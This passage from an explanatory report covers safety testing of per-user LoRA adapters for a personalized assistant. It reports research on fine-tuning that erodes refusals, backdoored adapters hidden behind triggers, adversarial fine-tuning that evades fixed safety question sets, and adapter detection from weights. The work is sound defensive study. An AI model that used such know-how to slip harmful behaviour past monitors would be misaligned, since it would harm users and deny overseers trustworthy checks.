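Freezing helped somewhat. Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, rated fewer replies unsafe for all six models, and for one of them the share rated unsafe fell from around 90% to between 23% and 63%. Freezing also worked when there was little harmful data. Llama still refused harmful requests with ten harmful examples, but not with 25. In mixed sets of 100 examples, it still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% were.

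Most users are not attackers, so a personal adapter is closer to the mixed case, and freezing may be worth having as one safeguard among several. But these experiments don't show whether the share of bad examples matters or their number. If 5% of a 10,000-message history were bad, that would be 500 examples, far more than the 25 that defeated the freeze on Llama.

Results from Lee and colleagues, who did not test RefusalGuard itself, make its stress test look less demanding. That test used ten harmful examples, and Lee and colleagues found that plain freezing also withstood ten on the same Llama model. The two experiments used different examples, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, a provider should want to see RefusalGuard withstand 100 such examples before relying on it.

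Repairing the adapter after training was no more dependable. Removing the two strongest directions from the update restored refusal on four models after short fine-tuning. But when Llama was trained for eight passes through the data instead of three, the same repair restored only 35% of the original refusal rate, which is discouraging for a provider that retrains every night.

### Eight numbers per user

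A stricter approach is to leave training very little to change. In LINEUP, the system that Sui and colleagues built, the provider learns the possible directions of change in advance from other users. For a new user, the system first adds to each adapted weight matrix

D = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

where each F is a shared low-rank matrix and the proportions w depend on the user's history and the current question. It then shifts the internal signal h, at selected words, to

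h + Vc

where V is a shared matrix with eight columns and c holds the user's eight numbers. Training for that user adjusts only c.

This design guarantees limits on the adaptation, whatever the user's history contains. The proportions w are never negative and add up to one, so D is a weighted average of matrices the provider already has and cannot be larger than the largest of them. The second step can move the signal only along eight known directions in each layer, and Sui and colleagues prove a bound on how far training can move c from its starting point.

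These guarantees apply to signals, however, so behaviour along those directions could still be bad. One direction might make the model both warmer and more willing to agree with a mistake. Such a flaw could affect any user, but sharing directions is arguably still better for oversight, because the provider can study eight shared directions much more thoroughly than ten million private ones.

Unusually for a limit, this one does not seem to have reduced performance on the benchmark, where LINEUP beat its rivals. In predicting star ratings, its error on one measure was 11.4% lower than the strongest rival's. The tasks are narrow, though. In a separate analysis, eight dimensions per layer kept only about 30% to 35% of the useful correction that a person's history offered for new questions. An assistant that has to learn someone's habits across their whole life may need more dimensions.

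### A removable personal part

*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) addresses a different risk, that one user's data ends up in weights everybody uses. The design has a frozen shared model, four shared adapters for subjects such as code and security, and a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes for each user. The folder holds a rank-4 personal adapter, a set of preferences among the shared adapters, and vectors that adjust style. Training on a user's data may change only that user's folder, so deleting the folder removes everything the system learned about that user.

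To check a removal, Schneider and colleagues generate replies to general questions without the folder and compare how often each word-piece appears in them and in stored replies from the unpersonalized model. The check passes if

KL(without folder ‖ stored baseline) ≤ max(2σ, 0.15)

where σ is the divergence that chance alone produces between two sets of unpersonalized replies. It was about 0.15, so the limit in practice was about 0.3. Phi-3.5-mini passed 82% of the comparisons and Llama-3.1-8B passed 89%.

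Schneider and colleagues attribute the failures to chance, which is very likely right, since the program ran the same shared weights both times. But if a check fails 11% to 18% of the time when the weights haven't changed, a failure is weak evidence of a problem. The result also depends heavily on the chosen limit. At 1σ the pass rates drop to 24% and 17%, and at 3σ they rise to 97% and 99%. The separation itself provides the real assurance, so an auditor would learn more by confirming that no training job can write user data into the shared weights.

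The design guarantees that the provider can delete what a user's adapter learned, and that one user's adapter does not affect another user's answers. It does not make the adapter safe while it is running, and deleting the folder does not remove text memories stored elsewhere, such as the line about avoiding clinics.

The drawback is that the adapter is small and the personalization is, in Schneider and colleagues' words, "deliberately moderate". They have not yet measured what a higher-rank adapter would add, and they tested only four invented users, each with a different speciality. Keeping everything about a person in one folder also makes that information easier to steal.

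### Filters outside the model

A filter is a separate classifier that checks the user's message or the model's reply and can block it. If the provider uses the same filter for everyone and never trains it on a user's data, no personal adapter can weaken it. The adapter can still change the text that the filter checks, so the filter is not certain to catch a particular harm.

The choice of filter also determines what counts as safe. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, Llama Guard and a simple check for explicit refusals gave different results on 9,653 of 91,090 replies. In 92% of those cases, Llama Guard rated the reply safe although the model had not explicitly refused. Many of those replies may well have been harmless, so these figures are not error rates. A provider would count harmless replies as failures only if it had promised refusals rather than safe text.

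"Double the dose" is even harder to judge, because it is correct advice for some patients and medicines, and a filter that checks only the reply cannot distinguish those cases from the dangerous ones. The provider could replace every reply that recommends changing a prescribed dose with a referral. This would have prevented the injury in the medicine case if the filter had recognized the sentence, but it would also block some correct answers, such as one that repeats a doctor's written instructions for raising a dose gradually.

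### Returning to an earlier version

Automatic rollback replaces the current adapter with a saved one when a check fails, which restores the earlier weights exactly. This is mechanically easy if the adapters are separate files. In the medicine case, each would take up about 8 megabytes at two bytes per weight. But each adapter is tied to its shared model, so a provider that upgrades that model must either keep the old one or regenerate the adapters, as Schneider and colleagues note for their own design.

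The provider often can't tell which earlier version of an adapter to restore. If the adapter in the medicine case drifted a little each night for six months, yesterday's version would probably have given the same advice. The provider could remove the adapter and use the shared model, which at least has a test record, but the user would lose everything useful the adapter had learned.

Rollback also leaves the user's data in place. Unless the provider pauses retraining and sets the suspect conversations aside, the next nightly run will train on them again and may bring the problem back. Restoring an adapter does not change the line in memory, so the provider has to deal with that separately. Rollback also starts only when a check fails, and in the medicine case the provider had no check that would have caught the answer about the dose.

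## Testing a sample when there are too many variants

None of those limits guarantees a safe answer about a prescription, so the provider in the medicine case still has to test its variants. There are far too many to test one by one. Suppose the provider described each user by only 20 yes-or-no traits, such as whether the person distrusts doctors, takes a prescribed medicine or lives alone. The traits can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and asking 100 questions for each combination would produce over 100 million replies to check. Real adapters vary far more, because their weights are continuous and two people with the same 20 traits will have different adapters. The provider also replaces all the adapters every night.

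A provider can check every adapter automatically with little compute, but it can run a test with many realistic questions only on a sample of them. The conclusions it can draw from that test depend on how it picks the sample.

### Random samples of real variants

The simplest way to test a sample is to pick n users at random, copy their variants and put the same questions to each copy. Using copies keeps the test questions out of the memory stored for each user and out of the next night's training. Even if every sampled variant passes, there may be bad ones outside the sample, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how many.

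Let p be the share of all variants that would fail the test. One randomly chosen variant passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

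p ≈ 3/n

If a provider tests a random sample of variants and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is no higher than about three divided by the number tested. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 variants with no failures, the limit is 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to 10,000 affected users out of 10 million. To lower that to 100 users, the provider would have to test about 300,000 variants and find no failures. If one of the 3,000 fails, the limit rises to about 16,000 users.

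*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. It also notes that the limit can be much higher than the true rate. A sample of 3,000 clean variants is consistent with 10,000 affected users, but also with none.

The rule also applies to subgroups, but the limit is often higher. If only 30 of the 3,000 sampled users distrust doctors, the limit for people like them is 3/30, or 10%. The provider could get a much lower limit by sampling that group separately. If 100,000 users distrust doctors and take a prescribed medicine, 3,000 clean variants from among them would limit the number affected to about 100. But to find these users, the provider has to search people's chats for signs of distrust and illness.

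This assumes a random sample. A provider can't easily copy adapters stored on users' devices, and some people will refuse to let anyone test a model trained on their private conversations. If the people with the most sensitive histories refuse most often, the limit applies only to a population that excludes them.

### Bad variants that pass

The rule of three counts variants that would fail the test, but a dangerous variant may pass by luck. Suppose a variant gives dangerous advice on one relevant question in 1,000. The chance that 100 such questions catch it is

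1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

so the test misses it more than nine times out of ten. If all the bad variants are like this, 3,000 clean results limit their share to 3/(3,000 × 0.095), or about 1%. That would be 105,000 users instead of 10,000. Each of these variants does less harm than one that fails constantly, but if their owners ask ten relevant questions a year, they will get about 1,050 dangerous answers between them.

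By the same arithmetic, catching such a variant with 95% probability takes about 3,000 questions. Testing 3,000 variants this way would require about 9 million replies.

A provider with a fixed budget of 300,000 replies could ask 3,000 variants 100 questions each, or 300,000 variants one question each. If bad variants fail half the time, the second plan lowers the limit from 10,000 users to 200. If they fail once in 1,000 questions, the plans are almost equally good. If the provider can afford to load so many adapters, asking more variants fewer questions is therefore the better way to estimate how common bad variants are, but it reveals very little about any one person's variant.

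### Covering combinations of traits

Random sampling will mostly pick ordinary users and may never pick one with an unusual combination of traits. Software testers have a method for this, since programs also have too many combinations of settings to try. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, reports that most failures depend on only a few settings at once. In a NASA database application, 67% of the failures depended on only one setting, and 93% depended on at most two.

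A tester who believes this can try every pair of settings instead of every full combination, using a covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per setting. In a pairwise array of yes-or-no traits, for any two columns, each of the four possible pairs (no-no, no-yes, yes-no and yes-yes) appears in at least one row.

For 20 traits, eight rows are enough. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe the construction. Fill the first row with "no". In the remaining seven rows, give each trait exactly four "yes" entries, using a different set of four rows for each trait. To see that this works, take any two traits:

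- The first row supplies no-no.
- Their sets of four rows differ, so each trait has a "yes" in some row where the other has a "no".
- Two sets of four can't fit into seven rows without overlapping, so some row supplies yes-yes.

There are 35 ways to choose four rows out of seven, so eight tests can cover up to 35 traits. Seven tests can cover at most 15, so 20 traits need at least eight. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022), part of the documentation for the mathematics program Sage, shows the software building an eight-row array for 20 traits and confirming that it covers every pair.

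Here are four of the 20 columns in one such array.

| Profile | Distrusts doctors | Takes a prescribed medicine | Lives alone | Wants short answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | yes | yes |

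Pairwise coverage can miss failures that depend on three or more traits. No profile in the table combines distrust of doctors, use of a medicine and a preference for short answers. If the assistant drops its referral to a pharmacist only when all three are present, testing these eight profiles won't detect the failure. Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs. Covering larger combinations still takes fairly few tests. For ten traits, the smallest arrays have 6 rows for pairs, 12 for triples and 24 for groups of four, compared with 1,024 full combinations.

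The method may not suit language models. The figures on failures come from conventional software, where a faulty combination usually triggers the bug every time. A model may give a bad answer to only one question in 1,000, so testers must ask many questions for each profile. Two adapters built from the same profile may also behave differently. Testers also have to reduce traits that come in degrees, such as distrust of doctors, to a yes or a no.

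The guarantee also depends on which traits the tester thought of. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes this point about how testers define factors when applying covering arrays to models that answer questions about images. The paper judges a reduced set of tests by the failures those tests find, because earlier work on neural networks had shown that higher coverage does not always reveal more defects.

If a test of eight constructed profiles finds no bad variants, the result cannot be used to estimate how many users have one. The provider chose the profiles for variety rather than at random, so the rule of three does not apply.

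### Simulated users

A row in a covering array is a list of traits, but the provider needs months of conversation to train an adapter. It can generate that conversation by having another language model play a user with those traits. This is cheap and protects real people's privacy, but simulated users differ from real ones in ways that matter for testing.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 models played the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and judgement, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to supply all the information at once, and when the assistant made a mistake, they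 quietly tried something else instead of objecting as a person would have. This made the assistant look more successful than it was with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users.

Averages can hide these errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an assistant had succeeded half the time overall with simulated users. With real Americans it succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the differences were larger within groups of tasks. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance probably explains part of these differences, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by only five simulated attempts each. Simulated results were also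 less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 points, than for speakers of Standard American English, with an average error of 11.7. In a separate comparison on all 115 shopping tasks, changing the model that played the user changed the success rate by up to 9 points.

These studies covered customer service, and neither trained a model on the conversations, but the weakness they found is serious for the medicine case. Someone who distrusts doctors argues, complains and returns to the subject for months. If a simulated version of that person accepts the first sensible reply, an adapter trained on the simulated chats will probably learn much less distrust than the adapter trained on the real person's chats did.

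Small omissions from a simulated user can also matter. Guo and colleagues found that whether memory weakened a model's protection of privacy depended partly on whether the stored memories contained explicit personal details. Testing with a simulated user who has no address or phone number would make the privacy risk look smaller than it is. Wang and colleagues recommend checking simulated users against answers from real accounts like those in their study, and a provider has many more such accounts than outside researchers do.

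### Deliberately extreme histories

A simulated user doesn't have to be typical when the aim is to find failures. The provider can simulate six months of conversations in which the user rejects every referral and praises the assistant for agreeing, train an adapter on them, and then ask the adapted model about a prescription.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated hostile user to keep pressing models that had at first refused harmful requests. The share of safe replies fell from nearly all to about 45% by depth 11 in the conversation. Later, the simulated user's messages became less harmful but the models' replies continued to get worse, which suggests that the earlier conversation was affecting them. This happened within a single conversation, without any change to the weights. It is not known whether months of training on milder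 pressure would have a similar effect, but a provider could test this directly.

A failure under these conditions proves that the procedure can produce a dangerous variant, but it doesn't show how many users have one. A pass is some evidence that variants adapted to milder histories are safe. It is not conclusive, because a model might respond carefully to open hostility to doctors, yet go along with a user who only sounds tired of appointments.

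### Who judges the answers

Every method above produces thousands of replies, and providers generally use another language model to judge which are bad. This works well for some questions and badly for others.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested a research assistant that builds a profile of each user from academic papers and tailors reports to them. The assistant did well in tests with synthetic users and model judges. They then interviewed 21 computer science researchers who used it and collected 1,044 judgements. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what they saw, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the 16 automatic measures had missed. One was treating something true of a few of a person's papers as true of the person in general, which is an obvious risk for personal adapters too.

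Next, they asked four model judges to predict which outputs the users had disliked. The judges saw the same material as the users, along with six worked examples. Each disliked output came with two that the same user had liked, so a judge that always guessed "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None did significantly better than that. Changing the number of examples or simplifying the question did not help much. Balepur and colleagues think a judge trained on more data from real users might succeed.

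This is strong evidence against using an off-the-shelf judge to measure whether personalization suits people, at least for this kind of tool. It is weaker evidence about safety, because predicting someone's taste is harder than recognizing harmful instructions, and the judge Guo and colleagues used for harmful replies nearly always agreed with human annotators. The dose question is between the two in difficulty. A judge given only the reply has the same trouble as a filter, but one also given the prescription and the maximum safe dose has a much easier task. A provider should therefore attach those facts to its medical test questions and have pharmacists check the judge.

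### Testing the adaptation procedure

If a provider replaces all its variants every night, even a sample that passes every test is out of date the next day. The adaptation procedure, the fixed method that turns a user's data into an adapter, stays in use for longer. To test it, the provider draws users at random, runs the procedure on their histories and tests the resulting variants. If 3,000 variants pass, the provider can infer that the procedure would produce a failing variant for at most about 1 in 1,000 similar users, including those it has never tested.

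For that claim to hold, the test users have to come from the population that will use the product, and they must have played no part in developing the procedure. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, show why the second condition matters. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays on many people's devices. They set aside some users completely, then set aside part of the data from everyone else. This let them measure

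participation gap = error on new users − error on new data from known users

They found a gap in all six tasks they tried, so a test on new data from familiar users would have been too optimistic. The size of the gap also depended on how they made the users. It was clear when they grouped images of handwritten digits by writer, but it almost disappeared when they created artificial users by giving each a different mix of digits, because those users no longer had their own handwriting. Invented users who differ only in a list of traits could mislead a provider in the same way.

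Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy in a single shared model, but they note that the same split works for models fine-tuned for each user. Most theoretical work on federated learning still focuses on new data from known users, according to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025).

In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure at Google on users who were not in its training data. A second network, trained once on many people's data, reads examples of a user's writing and produces an adapter without further training. On two of three writing tasks, the procedure improved results for more than three quarters of new users in almost every configuration. They measured how closely the output matched the user's words and did not test safety. They warn that the method would serve a person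 badly if nobody in the training data resembled them. A random sample contains few such people, so good results for most users are weak evidence of how well the method works for this group.

Chance in training is another source of error. Sui and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their analysis of separately trained adapters by repeatedly resampling users while keeping each trained adapter fixed. They note that this measures how much the result depends on which users they sampled, but not how much it would change if they retrained the same adapters with different random seeds. Fraser and colleagues found that the seed alone could noticeably change a model's safety, so the provider should use a fresh seed for each test adapter and retrain some users' adapters several times.

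The claim also stops applying when a new shared model or a change in the training settings creates a different procedure, or when a launch in another country brings in different users. With nightly retraining, a test of adapters after 30 updates does not cover the user in the medicine case, whose adapter had been through about 180. The provider can run 180 updates in quick succession on an old history, but the assistant's replies in that history came from earlier variants. If the new procedure would have made the assistant more agreeable in the second month, the user's later messages would have been different too, and the old history does not contain those messages. Following a group of real users over time avoids this problem but takes six months.

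### A test plan for the medicine case

A plan could look like this, with illustrative numbers. The "medical questions" are ordinary questions about medicines, and the judge receives the prescription and safe limits with each one.

| Step | What the provider does | What it may claim if nothing fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the judge | Pharmacists write 300 dangerous replies for the judge to rate | The judge misses at most about 1% of dangerous replies like these |
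| Cover pairs of traits | Build eight profiles, write three histories for each, train adapters and ask each one 100 medical questions | Every pair of the 20 traits appeared in the test without a failure; no claim about how many users are at risk |
| Try extreme histories | Train adapters on 50 simulated users who reject medical advice for six months, with 180 updates each | The procedure withstood these 50 histories; no claim about how many users are at risk |
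| Sample new users | Run the procedure on 3,000 random users who played no part in its design, and ask 100 medical questions each | At most about 1 in 1,000 users (10,000 people) have a variant that would fail this test; for variants that fail on one question in 1,000, the limit is about 105,000 people |
| Sample the group most at risk | Do the same for 3,000 of the 100,000 users who distrust doctors and take a medicine | At most about 100 people in this group have a variant that would fail this test |
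| Repeat | Draw new samples every month and after any change to the shared model or the procedure | The limits apply to current users and the current procedure |

The limits in the table are at 95% confidence. The two that count users also assume that few people refuse to take part and that the judge is accurate.

If a variant fails, the provider has to find the fault and change the procedure, rather than just delete that adapter and report the other 2,999 as clean. It then has to test again on new users, because the old sample is no longer independent once the provider has used it to decide what to change.

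## Checking each adapter before it is used

A sample can show that bad variants are rare, but it can't tell the provider which users have one. To find out, the provider has to check every new adapter before it goes into use. In the medicine case that means 10 million checks a night, so each has to be short and automatic. A release check could go like this:

1. Confirm that the adapter belongs to the shared model now in service.
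2. Compute some statistics from the adapter's weights and look for anything unusual.
3. Load the adapter and ask a short fixed set of safety questions.
4. Compare the answers with those of the previous adapter and the shared model.
5. Release the adapter if it passes. Otherwise hold it, leave the previous one running and test further. If the previous one fails too, roll back to an older adapter or to the shared model.

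Companies already run checks like this on models that their customers fine-tune. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, such as self-harm and illicit advice. OpenAI, which is now winding down its fine-tuning platform, blocks a model if too many of its answers in one category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a service that screens the training data and then simulates conversations with the finished model. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable". A provider of personal adapters would also need to keep the answers to compare one night's adapter with the next.

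### Matching the adapter to the shared model

An adapter made for one model will often load into another of the same shape without an error message. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) looked at how often this could happen with public adapters. They searched Hugging Face, a website where people share models, for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and picked 40 at random for each model. To pass, an adapter had to name exactly the right model in its settings file and have a total weight change larger than 1, on the same measure that a cap would use.

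Only 6 of the 80 passed, all of them for Llama. Eighteen did not load at all. Of the 62 that did, 41 named a different model and 11 had a weight change close to zero. (That leaves at least four failures unexplained.)

An adapter that does not match the shared model can greatly reduce accuracy. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had come from Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a combination of four sound adapters, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. But when they tested it alone on ten short prompts, its results looked much like those of the sound adapters, so a few quick questions are no substitute for checking the match. The model name in a settings file can also be wrong, so it is safer to compare a checksum, a short code computed from the contents of the shared model's files.

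The 6 in 80 figure is weak evidence of how many of a provider's own adapters would fail. The sample came from search results, and many of the "mismatched" adapters probably work well on the model their makers intended. A provider trains all its adapters on one shared model with one program, so there should be almost no mismatches on an ordinary night, though there could be 10 million after a botched upgrade. Apple published a separate training toolkit for each version of its system model, and developers had to retrain their adapters when the model changed. It has since stopped supporting adapters, according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum.

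A near-zero adapter also means something different here. It is normal for a new user, but after six months of chats it suggests that the training job failed. Neither test checks for harm, and Aharon and colleagues note that an adapter with dangerous behaviour could pass both.

### Looking for harm in the weights

A rank-8 adapter can change a matrix in eight directions, each with a strength called a singular value. A program can compute how strong the change is overall, how much of it lies in the strongest direction, and whether it points the same way as the changes made by harmless adapters. These checks take very little compute because they don't require running the model.

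*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether such statistics reveal a harmful adapter. Paul made 38 adapters for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy, trained on answers that people had preferred. Fourteen were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Paul swapped the labels, so eight learned to prefer the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Another ten were made by steering, which writes a chosen change directly into the adapter without training. The last four were left over from a pilot.

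A simple classifier separated healthy from altered adapters perfectly, but the test set had only 11 adapters. The healthy adapters were also trained differently from those trained with DPO, so the classifier may partly have detected the training method rather than the harm. That difference alone would not explain why the classifier could also tell the two DPO groups apart, though this result is based on about five test adapters.

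After training on healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier failed completely on steering adapters, a method it had not seen, and rated every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter. This failure matters less in practice because the steering adapters produced only gibberish and nobody would have released them. Llama Guard rated 99.4% of the gibberish unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 samples, so the choice of judge matters here too. It is unclear how the classifier would do on an unfamiliar method that works.

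Paul then put 330 harmful requests to the models. Those trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% of the requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between two clusters, with healthy adapters scoring near 0 and DPO adapters near 1. The adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored near 1 but complied with only 15.3%, so a provider looking for harmful compliance would have held them back with little reason.

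Other researchers have looked for backdoors, harmful behaviours that an attacker hides behind a trigger phrase. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and classified every test adapter correctly on three model families. But they tested only 50 clean adapters per family, so by the rule of three the false alarm rate could be as high as 6%, which could mean 600,000 false alarms a night for the provider in the medicine case. They also trained a separate detector for each model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that a weight statistic that worked perfectly on one model was not much better than guessing on a larger one, while a test of the models' behaviour worked on both.

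A provider has one advantage over these researchers because it has one shared model and one training method, and can recalibrate when either changes. But all the harmful adapters in these studies were made harmful on purpose. Nobody seems to have tested whether an adapter that became dangerous through months of ordinary complaints about doctors can be detected from its weights. For now, a provider can reasonably use weight statistics to choose which adapters get extra questions, but not to excuse any adapter from the normal ones.

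The same information can help once a model is running. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitored how strongly each input activated the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. They caught 93% to 100% of replies to a hidden trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

### What a fixed set of questions misses

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) compared a fixed set of questions with a more flexible check. The researchers audited eight models made harmful by attackers' methods and five fine-tuned on harmless data, 20 times each. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of audits of harmless models, the fixed set, a standard list of 330 harmful requests, detected 19.4% of the attacks. The best auditing agent, a language model that could read the training data, question the model and run code, detected 56.2%.

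The attackers' methods are designed to hide the harm, so a fixed set of questions should do better on ordinary users' adapters. The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 harmless audits. The more useful result for personal adapters is that detection rose from 35.6% to 47.7% when the agent could adapt the standard requests to what it had read in the training data. In the medicine case, a program that had read the user's history could have asked about the prescribed medicine, which might not be on a general list.

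A fixed list also becomes less informative the longer a provider uses it. Engineers see which questions adapters fail and adjust the adaptation procedure until adapters pass them. After a year, the pass rate may measure performance on those 100 questions more than it measures safety. Like refusal tests, a list such as OpenAI's 13 categories, which mostly cover prohibited content, leaves out innocent questions about doses. The provider could keep a small part of the list fixed for comparison over time, regularly replace the rest from a pool that the engineers can't see, and add a few questions based on each user's history.

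It is hard to tell whether a new adapter is worse than the previous one. With 100 questions and a pass rate around 95%, chance alone can move the difference between two versions by about 6 points in either direction. Retraining adds more random variation, as Fraser and colleagues found with 150 saved versions of two models. Drops too small to notice can also add up over many nights, as small weight changes can, so the check should also compare each adapter with the shared model.

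Sometimes the check itself changes. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's safety check after training on data that had passed before, with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a repeat, which suggests a fault in the check. A provider can catch such faults by running each new version of its check on some old adapters.

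### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 0.1% of the 10 million adapters are harmful, and the check catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest:

harmful and flagged = 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

harmless and flagged = 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900

The check flags 109,400 adapters, and fewer than 9% of them are harmful. Harmless adapters outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than correct ones. The 95% detection rate is also generous. At the detection rate of the best agent Egler and colleagues tested, the check would catch 5,620 harmful adapters and release 4,380.

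The provider can run a second, longer check on the flagged adapters only. The table is based on the assumption that this second check also catches 95% of the harmful adapters that reach it.

| Checks | Harmful adapters flagged | Harmless adapters flagged | Harmful share of those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First check only | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| Second check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless adapters it receives | 9,025 | 999 | 90.0% |
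| Second check wrongly flags 30% of them | 9,025 | 29,970 | 23.1% |

The 1% figure is realistic only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same judge, and that judge flags any mention of overdoses, the second check will repeat many of the first one's false alarms. Adding the second check also raises the number of missed harmful adapters from 500 to 975.

A false alarm does little harm if the user keeps the previous day's adapter for another night. But having people review 109,400 adapters, at ten minutes each, would take about 2,300 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day. A good second check before human review would reduce that to about 210 reviewers.

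With nightly retraining, these checks and their errors recur every day. If false alarms are random, a user with a harmless adapter has an 84% chance of at least one in 180 nights. If they depend on the user's history, roughly the same 100,000 people could go without updates for months, and they may well be people who talk a lot about illness. Similarly, a check that misses a harmful adapter by chance will probably catch the next night's version, but a check with no questions about doses will miss an adapter that gives harmful advice about them every night.

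### What nightly testing costs

Asking each new adapter 100 questions would produce 1 billion replies a night. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-weight model on a rented graphics processor for $0.12 per 100,000 word-pieces. At that price, and with 200 word-pieces per reply, the provider would pay $240,000 a night, or about $88 million a year, which is under $9 per user. Handling many requests together should lower the cost, but judging the replies and loading the adapters would raise it.

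The second check requires far fewer replies than the first because so few adapters reach it. Asking 1,000 questions of each of the 109,400 flagged adapters adds about 11% to the number of replies. Egler and colleagues estimate that a simple version of their auditing agent costs about $1 per audit. At that price, auditing every adapter would cost $10 million a night, and auditing only the flagged ones would cost $109,400. But that version caught only 20.3% of the attacks.

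The easiest way to reduce testing is to retrain less often. Retraining weekly instead of daily would cut the number of tests to a seventh, and the provider could skip retraining for users who have said nothing new. It could also skip the test when an adapter's weights have barely changed since the last tested version, but this is riskier, because a small change in weights can still reverse an answer.

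### Adapters trained on the user's device

If the adapter never leaves a phone, the phone has to run the check. Google tried an early form of this with a keyboard that predicts the next word. In *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) had each phone train a personal model on the older four fifths of its user's typing, then test both that model and the shared one on the rest. The phone sent back only the scores. Across more than 500,000 phones, the best settings raised average accuracy from 16.6% to 19.0%, while the worst lowered it by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers proposed a gate that would accept or reject each personal model, but they measured accuracy, not safety.

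According to *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), one phone holds so little data that its result is very uncertain, and only results pooled over many phones are informative. The lack of data matters less for safety tests, because the provider can supply the questions. But the provider still has to trust the phone's report, and a modified app could report a pass for any adapter.

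Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for cloud servers that could let outsiders verify a model's test results without seeing its weights. The test runs in a sealed part of the processor, which signs a statement linking the exact model and test to the result. Outsiders can then trust the result if they trust the hardware maker. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor, so 100 replies of 200 tokens would take about three hours. The researchers expect newer hardware to be much faster. They did not test the prototype on phones.

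*VeriLoRA* (2025) offers a cryptographic proof that a LoRA training run followed the agreed procedure, without revealing anything else. A provider could use it to confirm that a phone had applied the right limits, though a correct procedure can still produce a harmful adapter from a bad conversation history. A simpler option would be for the phone to send each adapter to the provider, which would test it and then delete it. The conversations would stay on the phone, but the adapter might reveal some of their content.

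## Getting future changes approved in advance

In the checks described so far, the provider sets its own tests and pass marks. For a medical product, a regulator usually has to accept the evidence before the product goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A company that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again. If the assistant in the medicine case were a medical device and every new adapter counted as a significant change, the provider would have to file 10 million applications a night.

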